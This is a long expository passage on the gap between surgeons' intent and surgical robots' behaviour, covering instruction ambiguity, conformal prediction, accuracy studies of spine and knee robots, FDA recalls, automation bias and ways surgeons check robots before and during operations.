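When a robot does the wrong thing after a spoken instruction, the cause may be the wording, the model's interpretation of it, or the movement.

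| Failure | What the surgeon says | What the robot does | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | "Clip the tube", with two tubes in view | Picks one of them | Asking which tube |
| Clear instruction misread | "Clip the left tube" | Goes to the right tube | Showing its choice before it moves |
| Correct reading badly executed | "Clip the left tube" | Goes to the left tube but overshoots | More precise control, or correction on the way |

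A misinterpreted instruction and a poorly executed one can look the same from outside. When SRT-H's clip applier reached for both tubes, the policy may have misinterpreted which tube to clip, or it may have identified the correct tube and aimed badly. An observer can read the planner's sentence to check whether it named the correct tube, but how the policy interpreted that sentence is hidden in its parameters.

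Asking the surgeon a question resolves only ambiguity. A model that misinterprets "the left tube" in an instruction will probably misinterpret it again in the surgeon's answer.

### Deciding when to ask

A robot has to ask about some instructions to avoid guessing wrong, but it would be unusable if it asked about all of them. Researchers have used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask rather than act.

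The method needs calibration cases, which are past examples with known answers. Suppose a hospital collects 99 spoken instructions and records what the surgeon meant by each. For each instruction, the software computes a nonconformity score, which is higher when the correct interpretation fits the software's model less well.

When a new instruction arrives, the software scores every possible interpretation in the same way. For each interpretation it then computes

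*p* = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (99 + 1)

With a permitted error of 10%, it discards any interpretation for which *p* is 0.1 or less. If nine of the 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the interpretation's score, *p* is 10/100 and it discards the interpretation, but if ten are, *p* is 11/100 and it keeps the interpretation. The threshold is therefore the tenth highest calibration score, which is the 90th smallest. In general, with *n* calibration cases and a permitted error *α*, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

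Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.6. For "clip the tube", the left tube scores 0.3 and the right tube 0.4. Both scores are below 0.6, so the robot keeps both tubes as options and asks which one is meant. For "clip the left tube", the left tube scores 0.1 and the right 0.9, so the robot keeps only the left and goes ahead.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. The 99 calibration scores and the score of the new instruction's correct interpretation make 100 scores in total. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the others, the correct interpretation's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it passes the threshold if it is among the lowest 90. The robot therefore keeps the correct interpretation at least 90% of the time. This is true even if the model is poor, although with a poor model the robot will keep more interpretations and ask more often.

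However, fewer than 90% of the robot's actions may be right. Out of 1,000 instructions, the software may discard the correct interpretation 100 times. Suppose the robot asks for clarification on 600 of them and acts on the other 400. In the worst case, all 100 errors are among those 400, and a quarter of its actions are wrong.

The 90% is also an average over all instructions, so the error rate could be much higher for one surgeon's accent or for the few instructions where a mistake is dangerous. Errors also accumulate over an operation. If a surgeon gave 17 instructions, each with an independent 10% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 83%. A stricter error limit requires more data. With a 1% limit and 99 cases, the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores, and with fewer cases the software could never discard anything.

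The guarantee fails when new instructions differ systematically from the calibration cases, for example because the hospital has changed the camera, the type of operation or the model. The phase recogniser in the rabbit experiment shows how badly a model can perform with a different endoscope. Even when the guarantee is valid, it covers only how the robot interprets the words, so a robot that chooses the correct tube can still miss it.

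### Detecting an ambiguous instruction

A group at Nagoya University has applied conformal prediction to surgical instructions in two studies. The first, *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025), tried to recognise ambiguity from the text alone. "Adjust the position slightly and proceed" counts as ambiguous, but an instruction to tilt the endoscope 30 degrees downward does not.

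Five versions of a language model, each with a different prompt, rate an instruction from 0 (perfectly clear) to 10 (highly ambiguous). One reasons through the instruction step by step, and the other four check for unclear wording, missing context, incomplete procedures and safety risks. The software calculates the average rating and how much the five ratings differ, then compares these with results for 40 calibration instructions that people had labelled clear or ambiguous. It uses the comparison to test the two labels rather than possible interpretations of the instruction, and accepts the instruction only if the test rules out "ambiguous" but not "clear". Otherwise the robot can ask for clarification, with a hint such as "Specify the location of the tissue to be cut".

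The researchers ran the test on 40 instructions with two language models of similar size.

| | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions recognised | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Clear instructions recognised | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 82.5% |
| Safety-critical ambiguities recognised | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With Llama, the robot would have queried eight of the 20 clear instructions, which would soon irritate a surgeon. The last row is more worrying. Both models missed two of the five ambiguities most likely to cause harm, though five examples are too few to estimate a rate. Davila and colleagues do not say whether the 40 test instructions differed from the 40 used for calibration. If they were the same, accuracy on new instructions would probably be lower.

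In the comparison, the two models must have disagreed on at least five of the 40 instructions, although the rest of the system was the same. If a hospital switched from one model to the other, its robot would ask about different things.

### Filling the gap from what the tools can do

Many instructions are ambiguous on their own but clear to anyone watching the operation. If a surgeon says "cut" and scissors are the only cutting tool in view, the choice of tool is obvious. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) builds on this idea. An affordance is something a tool can do to an object.

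Their software first detects the tools and anatomy in the endoscope image, and a vision-language model describes what is happening, such as a grasper holding tissue. A language model then uses a list of which tools can perform which actions on which objects to check for a missing tool, an impossible action or an unclear target. The software uses conformal prediction to determine whether the instruction is clear enough to carry out.

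The researchers took 180 scenes from Cholec80, a set of videos of gallbladder removals, and paired each with a spoken request. They tested the system on 60 requests whose wording was ambiguous but could be clarified from the image. The system resolved 35 (58.3%), flagged 16 as uncertain (26.7%) and failed to resolve nine (15%). It resolved 75% of the requests in which the ambiguity was about which tools were present.

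In the 16 uncertain cases, the robot would have asked for clarification and lost only a little time. A confident wrong answer, such as cutting when the surgeon meant something else, would be more dangerous. The published results have no separate category for such errors, so it isn't possible to tell from those results how often they occur.

The 90% guarantee also cannot be relied on here, because the test requests did not come from the same source as the calibration cases. The other 120 scenes, used for calibration, had requests that were either completely clear or impossible to resolve from the image. The 60 test requests fell between these extremes.

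A robot can use a list of what each tool can do to rule out cutting with a grasper, but not to determine which tube the surgeon wants cut, because scissors can cut a duct and an artery equally well. For that, the robot would need to know how far the operation has progressed and what the surgeon intends to do next.

### From a spoken restriction to a constraint

Surgeons also use speech to restrict what the robot does. "Take off that bone, but stay away from the nerve" means little to a program that plans movements until something translates it into a constraint, which is a condition that every planned movement has to meet. For example:

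distance from bur to nerve ≥ 2 mm, at every moment until the bone is gone

The surgeon's sentence did not specify the nerve in the image, the 2 mm distance, the bur as the part to keep away, or when the rule ends. The model added these details in translation. The surgeon would probably agree with all of them if asked, but a different model might have added different ones.

The translation also leaves things out. A spinning bur heats the bone around it, and a surgeon who wants the nerve protected from the bur also wants it protected from heat. The constraint allows the bur to run 2 mm from the nerve for a minute. It also allows the robot's other arm to rest a suction tube on the nerve, or to pull on tissue that stretches it. A human assistant would avoid all this without being told, but a planner searches for the quickest movement that meets the written conditions, and that movement may well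 involve any of these things. Reading the constraint back to the surgeon helps only partly, because the surgeon is more likely to notice a wrong number than a missing rule.

A translation can also be too strict. Suppose the surgeon wants to hold the nerve gently aside before the last of the bone is removed. If the software applies the 2 mm rule to every instrument, the robot will block the movement.

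*From Decision to Action in Surgical Autonomy* (Zargarzadeh, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much an unspoken rule can matter. In the paper's simulation, a language model uses an image of several pools of blood to decide the order in which a robot should suction them. The model's instruction was to "prioritize and suction the blood effectively". In one scene, pool 4 was still bleeding and pool 1 contained a clot. The model put pool 4 first and pool 1 second, on the grounds that a clot might need special handling.

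The researchers then added a guideline to deal with active bleeding first, then larger pools, and clots last, because clotted blood has stopped flowing. This changed the order from 4, 1, 3, 2 to 4, 3, 2, 1. Both orders are reasonable readings of "effectively", but only the second matched the experts' priorities.

Even a correctly interpreted restriction can fail to reach the program that moves the suction tool. In this system, that program receives the shape of the tissue, the position of the tool and a map of the blood in the current target pool. In training, it earned points for removing blood and lost a few for moving the tool. If a surgeon asked the robot to keep off a nerve, the language model might interpret the request correctly and even confirm it, but the movement program has no input that could represent a nerve. The designers would have to add one and retrain the program.

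In their survey of robots that handle objects, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) list omitted constraints and wrongly identified goals among the hazards that can make a plausible action unsafe. They also warn against treating task completion as evidence of safety. Judged only on completion, a suction robot that cleared every pool of fluid would succeed even if it had pressed on the nerve throughout.

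Surgeons differ in what they leave unsaid, so designers who tried to write it all down would have to account for each surgeon's preferences. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of autonomous surgical assistants, 20 of which raised the problem of matching the robot's behaviour to these preferences, which vary with training, experience and approach. Some systems learn them from demonstrations by the individual surgeon. The same spoken instruction could then make the same robot move differently, depending on whose preferences it had loaded.

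## How large the errors are in practice

Surgeons measure how closely a robot followed its plan by scanning the patient again after the operation to see where the screw or implant ended up. The distance between the planned and final positions includes the effects of registration error, bending of the arm, slipping of the tool and anything the surgeon did by hand.

These studies compare a screw's actual path with the planned one, so they can verify whether the robot followed the plan but can't validate the plan itself. If a surgeon chooses a poor line for a screw and the robot guides the screw exactly along it, the measured error is zero.

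### Screws in the spine

Surgeons hold vertebrae together with metal screws driven through the pedicles, short bridges of bone close to the spinal cord and nerve roots. Most spinal robots in clinical use only hold or constrain a guide while the surgeon drills and inserts the screw (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*).

One surgeon at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India, used Medtronic's Mazor X on 250 patients. In *Accuracy Assessment of Planned Versus Actual Trajectories in Robotic-Assisted Spine Surgery*, Dave, Panthackel and colleagues (2026) compared the planned and actual positions of 1,170 screws from these operations.

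| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error at the entry point | 2.27 mm (standard deviation 1.5 mm) |
| Average error of angle in horizontal slices | 3.7° (standard deviation 3.7°) |
| Average error of angle seen from the side | 3.4° (standard deviation 3.2°) |
| Screws entirely inside the pedicle | 990 |
| Screws less than 2 mm outside it | 176 |
| Screws farther outside | 4 |

The average entry error is larger than the 2 mm margin in the nerve example, and the angular error adds to it. Over 40 mm of screw, a tilt of 3.7° moves the tip by 40 × tan 3.7°, or about 2.6 mm. Yet the surgeon had to reposition only four screws, because a pedicle is usually wider than the screw, which leaves some room for error. The same accuracy would be unsuitable for milling bone 2 mm from a nerve.

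The true entry error is probably larger than 2.27 mm, because Dave and colleagues measured only the difference between the entry point's planned and actual distances from the midline of the body. A screw that went in 3 mm too high, but at the correct distance from the midline, would count as having no error.

They also left out five of the original 255 patients because the surgeon abandoned the robot and switched to ordinary navigation, most often because the arm could not achieve the planned trajectory. Leaving these patients out makes sense in a study of screws that the robot guided, but it removes the operations in which the robot could not carry out the plan. Dave and colleagues cite a comparison in which surgeons abandoned the robot far more often with the earlier Renaissance model (22.7% of cases) than with the Mazor X (2.3%).

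The Ahmedabad study had no comparison group. *A Retrospective Cohort Study Comparing Robot-Assisted and Conventional Fluoroscopy-Guided Pedicle Screw Placement* compared 105 patients whose surgeons used a robot with 113 whose surgeons relied on live X-ray images. Placement was perfect in 93.3% of the robot group and 78.8% of the conventional group. At that rate, using the robot on about seven patients would prevent one imperfect result. Patients were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference could come from which patients the surgeons chose for the robot.

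Two reviews have summarised the meta-analyses of such comparisons. *Robot-assisted technique versus freehand technique for spine surgery* found that 12 of 15 meta-analyses reported significantly more screws placed perfectly with a robot, but only seven of 12 favoured the robot for "clinically acceptable" screws, which may stick out of the pedicle by up to 2 mm. *Is robot-assisted pedicle screw placement really superior to conventional surgery?* looked at 18 accuracy results from 12 meta-analyses. The robot was better in seven, equal in nine and worse in two, and the reviewers rated the quality of all 18 as low or very low.

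These tallies are a crude way to weigh evidence, since a trial included in several meta-analyses can be counted more than once. The results also vary with the type of operation. In surgery for scoliosis, a sideways curvature of the spine, *Accuracy and postoperative assessment of robot-assisted placement of pedicle screws* found the opposite pattern. The odds of an acceptable screw were 2.61 times as high with a robot, but the advantage for perfect screws could have been due to chance. Li and colleagues, who reviewed the field in September 2026, have moderate confidence that robots improve or preserve accuracy in many settings, though not that every robot is better in every procedure.

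### Alignment of the knee

In knee replacement, surgeons check the angle between the hip, knee and ankle. Many studies count a leg as an outlier if it ends up more than 3° from straight.

*Robotic vs. conventional total knee arthroplasty over two decades* compares outlier rates from four studies. Two of them tested ROBODOC, a robot that mills the bone under a surgeon's supervision. In the smaller study, with 30 operations in each group, 23.3% of legs were outliers after conventional surgery and none were after robotic surgery. In the larger, with 50 in each group, the rates were 24% and zero. With NAVIO, the handheld robot that works without a CT scan, 5.3% to 5.8% of legs were outliers, 10 to 19 percentage points fewer than with conventional surgery.

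These are large differences, although no outliers in 50 operations is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

Robots seem to help mainly by preventing large errors, a benefit that averages can hide. In partial knee replacement, *Robotic-Assisted unicompartmental knee arthroplasty restores native joint line height* found that the average leg angle differed by only 0.18° between operations with and without a robot. But the odds of an outlier were 2.92 times as high when surgeons worked by hand (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 5.12). If one leg is 4° too far inwards and another 4° too far outwards, the average is correct even though both legs are badly aligned.

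The usual definition of an outlier is a poor measure of the intent gap because it compares the leg with a straight line instead of with the surgeon's plan. Many surgeons now deliberately leave some legs slightly bowed to suit the patient. If the plan is a 4° bow, a leg that the robot leaves at exactly 4° counts as an outlier, while a leg left at 1° because of a 3° error does not.

The spread of results also combines error with differences in what surgeons planned for each patient. Wong, Abu Bakar Sajak and Chua (2024), in *Real-world accuracy of robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty*, measured 155 patients before and after surgery with the Mako robot. The average bow of the leg fell from 7.39° to 1.34°, with a standard deviation of 2.22° after surgery. These figures don't show how much of the remaining variation was error and how much was planned.

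*Accuracy and functional outcomes of robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty*, which followed 500 cases, reported an average deviation of 1.3° from the target and an outlier rate of 2.05% after 12 months. Its comparison with conventional surgery is weaker, because the conventional outlier rates of 13% to 38% came from other publications, with different surgeons and patients.

Even a direct comparison of robotic and conventional surgery can fail to isolate the robot's effect. *Functional alignment with robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty* (Wong, Che-Kamaruddin and colleagues, 2026) associated robotic surgery with fewer outliers and less early pain. However, the surgeons using the robot adapted the alignment to each patient, while the conventional surgeons used a standard mechanical alignment. The robotic group may have had less pain because of the robot, the different alignment target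 or both.

The hip–knee–ankle angle also describes the leg only from the front. According to *Accuracy of ROSA Knee System in Bone Cuts Orientation*, several studies had shown that Zimmer Biomet's ROSA Knee could achieve the intended angles in that view, but others reported low accuracy and many outliers in the side view. A knee can therefore pass the usual test even if a cut tilts too far forwards or backwards.

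### When a fault sends the robot to the wrong place

Manufacturers recall robots because of faults, not because of the typical error of a millimetre or two. In several cases, the fault made the robot move to the wrong place or keep cutting when it should have stopped. The FDA also counts corrections made at the hospital as recalls, so a recalled robot often stays in use.

ROSA Brain, a Zimmer Biomet robot, positions instruments for neurosurgery. In September 2019 the company recalled version 3.0 because its software could drive the arm to an incorrect position. The FDA (2019) counted 86 affected devices in the US, five complaints, one injured patient and no deaths. It placed the recall in Class I, the most serious category. Zimmer Biomet sent instructions for avoiding the fault, promised a warning label for each robot and arranged for engineers to install version 3.1.

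According to Zimmer Biomet (2019), the fault occurred only when staff followed a particular sequence of steps, after which the instrument's path no longer matched the mark on the patient's skin. The company said that users had noticed the problem in every case, either by eye or because of a software prompt, and that no patient suffered long-term harm. But these statements can only cover the cases the company knew about, since a wrong trajectory that nobody noticed would not have been reported.

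In 2017 Zimmer Biomet had already warned surgeons that ROSA's arm might not reach the desired position when sent there automatically, because of "an imperfect mathematical model" (MedTech Dive, 2019). The company's own staff had found the fault. RecallCheck's *ROSA Brain 3.0 Stereotaxic instrument Computer-assisted surgical device* (2017), a copy of an FDA entry, lists 16 robots under what appears to be the same recall.

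Another Class I recall followed in September 2021, for the brain application of ROSA One. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall ROSA One 3.1 Brain application* (2021) sets out the sequence that triggered the fault:

1. After registration, the robot shuts down, either because someone turns it off or unexpectedly.
2. Staff restart it, and the surgeon interrupts a movement by releasing the pedal.
3. The screen offers three choices, and the surgeon selects "Clear the robotic arm".
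4. The software asks for a calibration with no instrument attached.
5. The surgeon completes it and presses start, and the arm drives to an incorrect trajectory.

A surgeon could therefore cause the error by following the on-screen instructions. The safe response was to close the calibration window by pressing "Undo", which surgeons were unlikely to guess without a warning. The recall covered 119 robots in the US and 55 elsewhere, and the FDA attributed the fault to software design. Zimmer Biomet had received three complaints and knew that a surgeon had placed an electrode inaccurately. The company supplied warning labels and expected to finish installing corrected software by May 2022. The upgrade that fixed the 2019 fault was also version 3.1, but the FDA does not link the two faults.

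A 2015 recall covered 228 Mako units. The bur in the partial-knee application continued to spin outside the virtual boundary and after the surgeon had released the pedal and trigger (RecallCheck, *FDA Device Recall #Z-1128-2015*, 2015). Drawing the boundary more carefully would not have helped, because the software already had the right boundary when the failure occurred.

A single part can also cause an error. In 2020 Stryker recalled 12 attachments for Mako's hip application because a "characterization issue" could cause a discrepancy when the robot prepared the bone, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Mako Hip End Effector* (2020). Two surgeons could have given the same instruction and got different cuts if one of them was using a recalled attachment.

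Other faults affect what the surgeon sees. According to the FDA, Medtronic has warned Mazor X users that the display could lag during navigation or show a screw that does not match the one in use. Correcting the instrument's position from a delayed image can itself cause an error.

Some software recalls involve no wrong movement. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Stryker Mako 3.0 and 3.1* (2024) describes an error code that delayed treatment and became more frequent when staff switched applications, such as from knee to hip, without restarting. Counting all software recalls would therefore overstate how often robots depart from their plans.

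### What incident reports leave out

A December 2025 correction to the Mazor X illustrates how faults can go unreported. Medtronic's *URGENT* (2025), a letter to hospitals, lists seven software faults. One concerns a setting that defines how the planned screws relate to the patient's bone. If someone changes it during the operation and doesn't register the patient again, the planned screws may no longer line up with the real spine. No warning appears, and Medtronic had received no complaints about this fault.

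Another fault described in the letter froze the screen when staff imported a scan into the wrong patient's record. This one had led to five complaints, and its consequences included delay, surgery without the robot and additional surgery. Staff will notice a frozen screen, but a screw 3 mm from its planned position may look normal until someone compares it with the plan. Reports are therefore more likely to cover faults that interrupt the operation than faults that change its result without anyone noticing.

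The absence of complaints about the misalignment could mean that it never happened, or that surgeons blamed its effects on the registration, the patient's movement or their own drilling. Medtronic said that the faults had caused no known injuries but could, in rare circumstances, make the robot inaccurate enough to risk nerve injury. According to RecallCheck's *Mazor X robotic guidance system REF* (2025), the recall covers 549 systems and is in Class II, the class for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm.

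Even if every error were reported, calculating an error rate would require the number of operations. The 2019 ROSA recall involved 86 robots in the US and five complaints, but the FDA's notice does not give the number of operations surgeons performed with them. If each robot had performed 50 operations a year for two years, the rate would be one complaint per 1,720 operations. At ten operations a year, it would be one per 344. The risk would be higher in operations that followed the faulty sequence, but nobody counted how many did.

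The reporting categories also make these errors hard to measure. In the US, manufacturers and hospitals report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but there is no category for what the surgeon intended. Suppose a surgeon believes that the software measures the 2 mm margin around a nerve from the edge of the bur, but it measures from the centre. The bur damages the nerve even though the robot works as designed. Whoever reports this might call it an injury, a complication or a user error, but is unlikely to mention the misunderstanding unless someone investigates what the surgeon believed.

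If the surgeon notices the error in time and stops, it may never be reported, even though the gap between intent and behaviour was the same. A misplaced electrode may not count as harm either. MassDevice's *FDA issues Class I recall for Zimmer Biomet's Rosa One 3.1* reported no deaths or injuries in the 2021 ROSA recall, even though the fault had led to an inaccurately placed electrode.

Incident reports can prove that a type of failure exists and sometimes explain it in detail, but a low number of reports is poor evidence that the failure is rare. A high number is also hard to interpret, since it may reflect heavy use or conscientious reporting.

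### Whether robots reduce error overall

A robot's errors should be compared with those a surgeon would make without it, because surgeons who work by hand also miss their targets. Robots do well in this comparison. In the two ROBODOC trials, nearly a quarter of legs were outliers after conventional surgery, and none were after robotic surgery. The spinal evidence is less consistent but also tends to favour robots. A surgeon who refused to use a robot because of a few recalls could expose patients to larger and more frequent manual errors.

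The argument that robots improve patients' health is weaker. The review that found fewer outliers with knee robots did not find significantly better clinical results, and most of its patients had only mild deformities. In spinal surgery, Li and colleagues found inconsistent results for complications and repeat operations, and no consistent advantage in how patients reported their own condition.

One explanation is that the studies are too small. In the cohort of 218 spinal patients, surgeons had to revise misplaced screws in two patients (1.9%) in the robot group and four (3.5%) in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. If it were real, a trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a benefit has been neither shown nor ruled out.

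Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that better accuracy may stop helping beyond a certain point. Moving a screw from 1 mm outside the pedicle to completely inside improves its accuracy grade, but the patient may feel no difference. In knee replacement, the plan may also be wrong. About 20% of patients are dissatisfied after a total knee replacement, and following an unsuitable plan more precisely will not satisfy them.

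Robots can also repeat the same error across many patients. A slip of a surgeon's hand affects one patient, but the calibration fault in ROSA One was present in 174 robots, so surgeons in different countries could make the same error by following the same prompts. A trial with 50 patients in each group would almost certainly miss a fault that depends on a rare sequence of steps. Once engineers have found such a fault, however, they can correct it on every robot.

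Most of the evidence on soft tissue comes from robots that copy the surgeon's hand movements. *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which robotic assistance led to fewer complications in bladder removal and had benefits in prostate and kidney operations. But its literature search, which covered work up to March 2021, found no study that had evaluated how full or partial autonomy affects patients' outcomes. We therefore can't assume that a robot that carries out part of the operation itself would bring the same benefits.

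## What surgeons can check before and during an operation

When the calibration fault in ROSA One drove the arm to an incorrect trajectory, the surgeon may have followed every instruction on the screen. Someone in the room had to notice the error to prevent harm. Surgeons are responsible for noticing such errors in every robotic operation, but they have few ways to check what the robot is about to do.

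### Why checking is hard

A navigation screen shows the system's own estimates of where the tool and the nerve are, so it may not reveal a registration error. The surgeon could check the screen against the patient, but can't watch both at once when the monitor is separate. Many of the papers in *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* try to solve this problem. In the nerve example, bone also hides the nerve until the robot has almost reached it.

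The manufacturer usually owns the code that turns an instruction into movement. A surgeon can read "2 mm" on the screen, but can't read the code to check whether the robot measures that margin from the edge or the centre of the bur. George points out in *Robotic Surgical Administrative Readiness* that the vendor also controls software updates, so a robot bought in 2024 may operate differently by 2027. Lessons from earlier operations may then no longer apply.

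The surgeon also cannot rehearse the cut on the patient. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) covers tools for people who customise robots without being programmers. These users still need to test and debug their work, as professionals do. A surgeon who sets a boundary and a margin is in a similar position, but can't test them the way a factory worker can, by running a new program with nothing on the bench, correcting it and running it again. Practising on a plastic copy of the patient's bone can expose a bad plan, but not a bad registration on the day of the operation.

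Once the robot is moving, the surgeon may have very little time to react. A tool travelling at 10 mm per second crosses a 2 mm margin in 0.2 seconds, which is less than most people need to react even to a signal they expect. At 1 mm per second the surgeon has two seconds, which is enough to release a pedal but hardly enough to work out whether the robot or the screen is wrong. Automatic monitors can react faster, but only to problems their designers anticipated.

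The person doing the checking may not be a surgeon. In their study of registration checks, Cho and colleagues expect that staff without traditional clinical titles will increasingly do tasks such as the last check before drilling.

### Over-reliance on automated advice

People who work with a system that is usually right tend to stop questioning it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, another white paper from SAGES, warns that this bias can lead surgeons to passively accept an incorrect recommendation.

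The clearest measurements come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how artificial intelligence affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
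|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, which shows that years of practice are not a sufficient safeguard. The researchers simulated the AI product and chose how often it was wrong, so the percentages don't predict how often radiologists would be misled in a hospital.

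There is less evidence from surgery. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. After seeing experts' answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way. Leon and colleagues concluded that the surgeons had been too ready to accept plausible but incorrect reasoning, but some surgeons may instead have deferred too readily to the experts. The study also involved rating text, which is quite different from supervising a moving drill.

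In simulated operations on the bone behind the ear, systems that automatically stop the drill near critical structures reduced novices' risk of causing injuries but also left them less aware of the state of the operation. The benefits outweigh the loss of awareness while the system works, but if it fails, the person who has to take over knows less about the operation than they would have known without it.

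Surgeons' beliefs about their robots may add to the problem. For *Human–robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership* (2025), Merdin-Uygur, Ozturkcan and colleagues interviewed 11 staff at a Turkish public hospital that uses da Vinci. A heart surgeon told them, "The robot surgeon does whatever command is given", and concluded that any mistake would be the surgeon's fault. The researchers warn that this belief can create a false sense of infallibility. The heart surgeon's description is roughly accurate for a robot that copies the surgeon's hands, but a surgeon who believed it of a semi-autonomous robot would have no reason to look for an intent gap.

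### The argument that oversight has fallen behind

In their 2026 mini-review, Cho and colleagues argue that engineers have put much more effort into making robots autonomous than into helping people supervise them, even though people remain legally and ethically responsible for the result. They write that oversight becomes more important and more difficult as robots do more, because the surgeon moves from steering the robot to supervising it.

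They divide the checks a surgeon needs into three groups, following the usual description of a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts:

- *Sensing.* Does the system know where the instrument is in relation to the patient's anatomy?
- *Planning.* Is the recommended path or action right for this patient?
- *Action.* Is the robot carrying out the plan with safe movements and forces?

The order matters because errors are passed forward. Even a flawless plan, carried out exactly, will injure the nerve if the system has located the nerve incorrectly. Cho and colleagues therefore want information about uncertainty to be passed forward too. If registration gets worse during the operation, for example, the robot should change how it moves and give less weight to its AI recommendations. Existing systems treat these problems separately.

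The mini-review selects its examples and relies partly on its authors' own experiments, so its claim about neglect is a judgement rather than a measurement. For registration, at least, a count supports the claim. *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-Guided Interventions* surveyed the field in 2021 and found only four studies that used machine learning to verify a registration, none of which examined the overlaid images that a person would look at. It called the lack of work on verification "a regrettable omission". However, Mathias Unberath is an author of both reviews, so their opinions are not independent.

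### Touching a known landmark

In the simplest check on sensing, which needs no new technology, the surgeon touches a recognisable point on the patient, such as a bony ridge or the head of a screw, and looks at where the screen places the tip of the tool. If the tip is on the ridge but the screen shows it 4 mm away, something is wrong with the registration, the tracking or the tool's calibration. *Comprehensive review on endonasal endoscopic sinus surgery* advises surgeons to check the navigation's accuracy at the start of the operation and again as it goes on. Repeating the check matters because someone may have knocked the reference marker since the first one.

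The same review reports a usual target error of about 2 mm in sinus surgery. A gap of 1 or 2 mm at the landmark may therefore be normal for the system, and the surgeon can't use the check to confirm a 2 mm margin.

The choice of landmark also matters. If the registration is rotated by one degree about the centre of the markers, a landmark 20 mm from the centre appears only 0.35 mm out of place, while a nerve 150 mm away is out by 2.6 mm. If the landmark is on a smooth, flat surface, the plan could be 3 mm too far to one side and the screen would still show the tip resting on bone. The best landmark is therefore a sharp feature close to the nerve, but that is often the hardest place to reach before the operation has exposed it.

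Checking a landmark with a separate pointer does not test the calibration of the bur. Landmark checks also cannot show that the surgeon outlined a blood vessel instead of the nerve.

### Confidence indicators and explanations

A confidence indicator shows the surgeon the software's confidence in a result as a number, a colour or a warning. In their study of registration checks, Cho and colleagues used conformal prediction, the method described earlier for spoken instructions. If the software can't rule out either label, "accept" or "reject", the screen shows that the model is uncertain.

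A confidence indicator can direct attention to doubtful cases. It can't reveal when the model has discarded the correct label and kept the wrong one, because the screen looks the same as when the model is right. If a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 100 registrations and its confidence is well calibrated, about five will still be wrong, and the indicator doesn't show which five.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability shown to two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify, and that time pressure in surgery makes over-reliance more likely. For example, "97.43%" looks more precise than "about 97%", though both may rest on the same evidence.

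Explanations are meant to let the surgeon judge the model's reasoning as well as its result. If a heat map like the one in the registration study is brightest at the edge of the operating table, the surgeon has good reason to reject the result. A heat map that is brightest over the correct vertebra shows only that the model used the right part of the image, which it may still have misread.

In the experiment with five engineers, help from the model generally reduced perceived workload, and explanations raised trust. But when the model was wrong, participants with explanations did not consistently do better than they had without help. An aid that increases trust without helping people detect errors could worsen automation bias, though this study is too small to show whether it does.

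Explanations for planning are at an earlier stage. The mini-review describes most of the work as conceptual and suggests that heat maps could one day show why software chose a particular path for a screw. Most current robots keep AI recommendations separate from execution, which is a cruder safeguard. The surgeon has to turn a suggestion into a command, and can check it before doing so. A more closely integrated system would remove that opportunity unless its designers deliberately kept it.

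### Previewing the robot's movement

A simulated preview shows the surgeon an animation of the arm and tool moving through a model of the patient before the real robot moves. Engineers call the model a digital twin if it is detailed and kept up to date with the real operation. The mini-review presents digital twins as a promising possibility but cites no trial in which surgeons caught more errors with them.

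A preview could reveal mistakes that a list of settings would not show. The surgeon might see that the tool approaches from the wrong side, that the arm will hit the retractor holding the wound open, or that the software has put the screw in the neighbouring vertebra. It could also reveal a misunderstanding about the boundary. If the animation shows the edge of the bur touching the nerve, the surgeon can see that the software measures the 2 mm from the bur's centre.

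A surgeon can check the robot's planned motion in a preview only if the preview uses the same rules as the robot. A simplified animation might draw the tool as a thin line, which would hide any problem caused by the width of the bur. The preview also can't show what the model leaves out, such as how the arm bends under load or how soft tissue moves when the tool touches it.

Learned policies are even harder to preview. A milling robot's full path is stored before the operation, but SRT-H generates about two seconds of movement at a time and then processes new camera images. A preview of anything beyond those two seconds would have to predict how the policy will respond to images the cameras haven't captured yet.

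### Augmented reality and a drilling experiment

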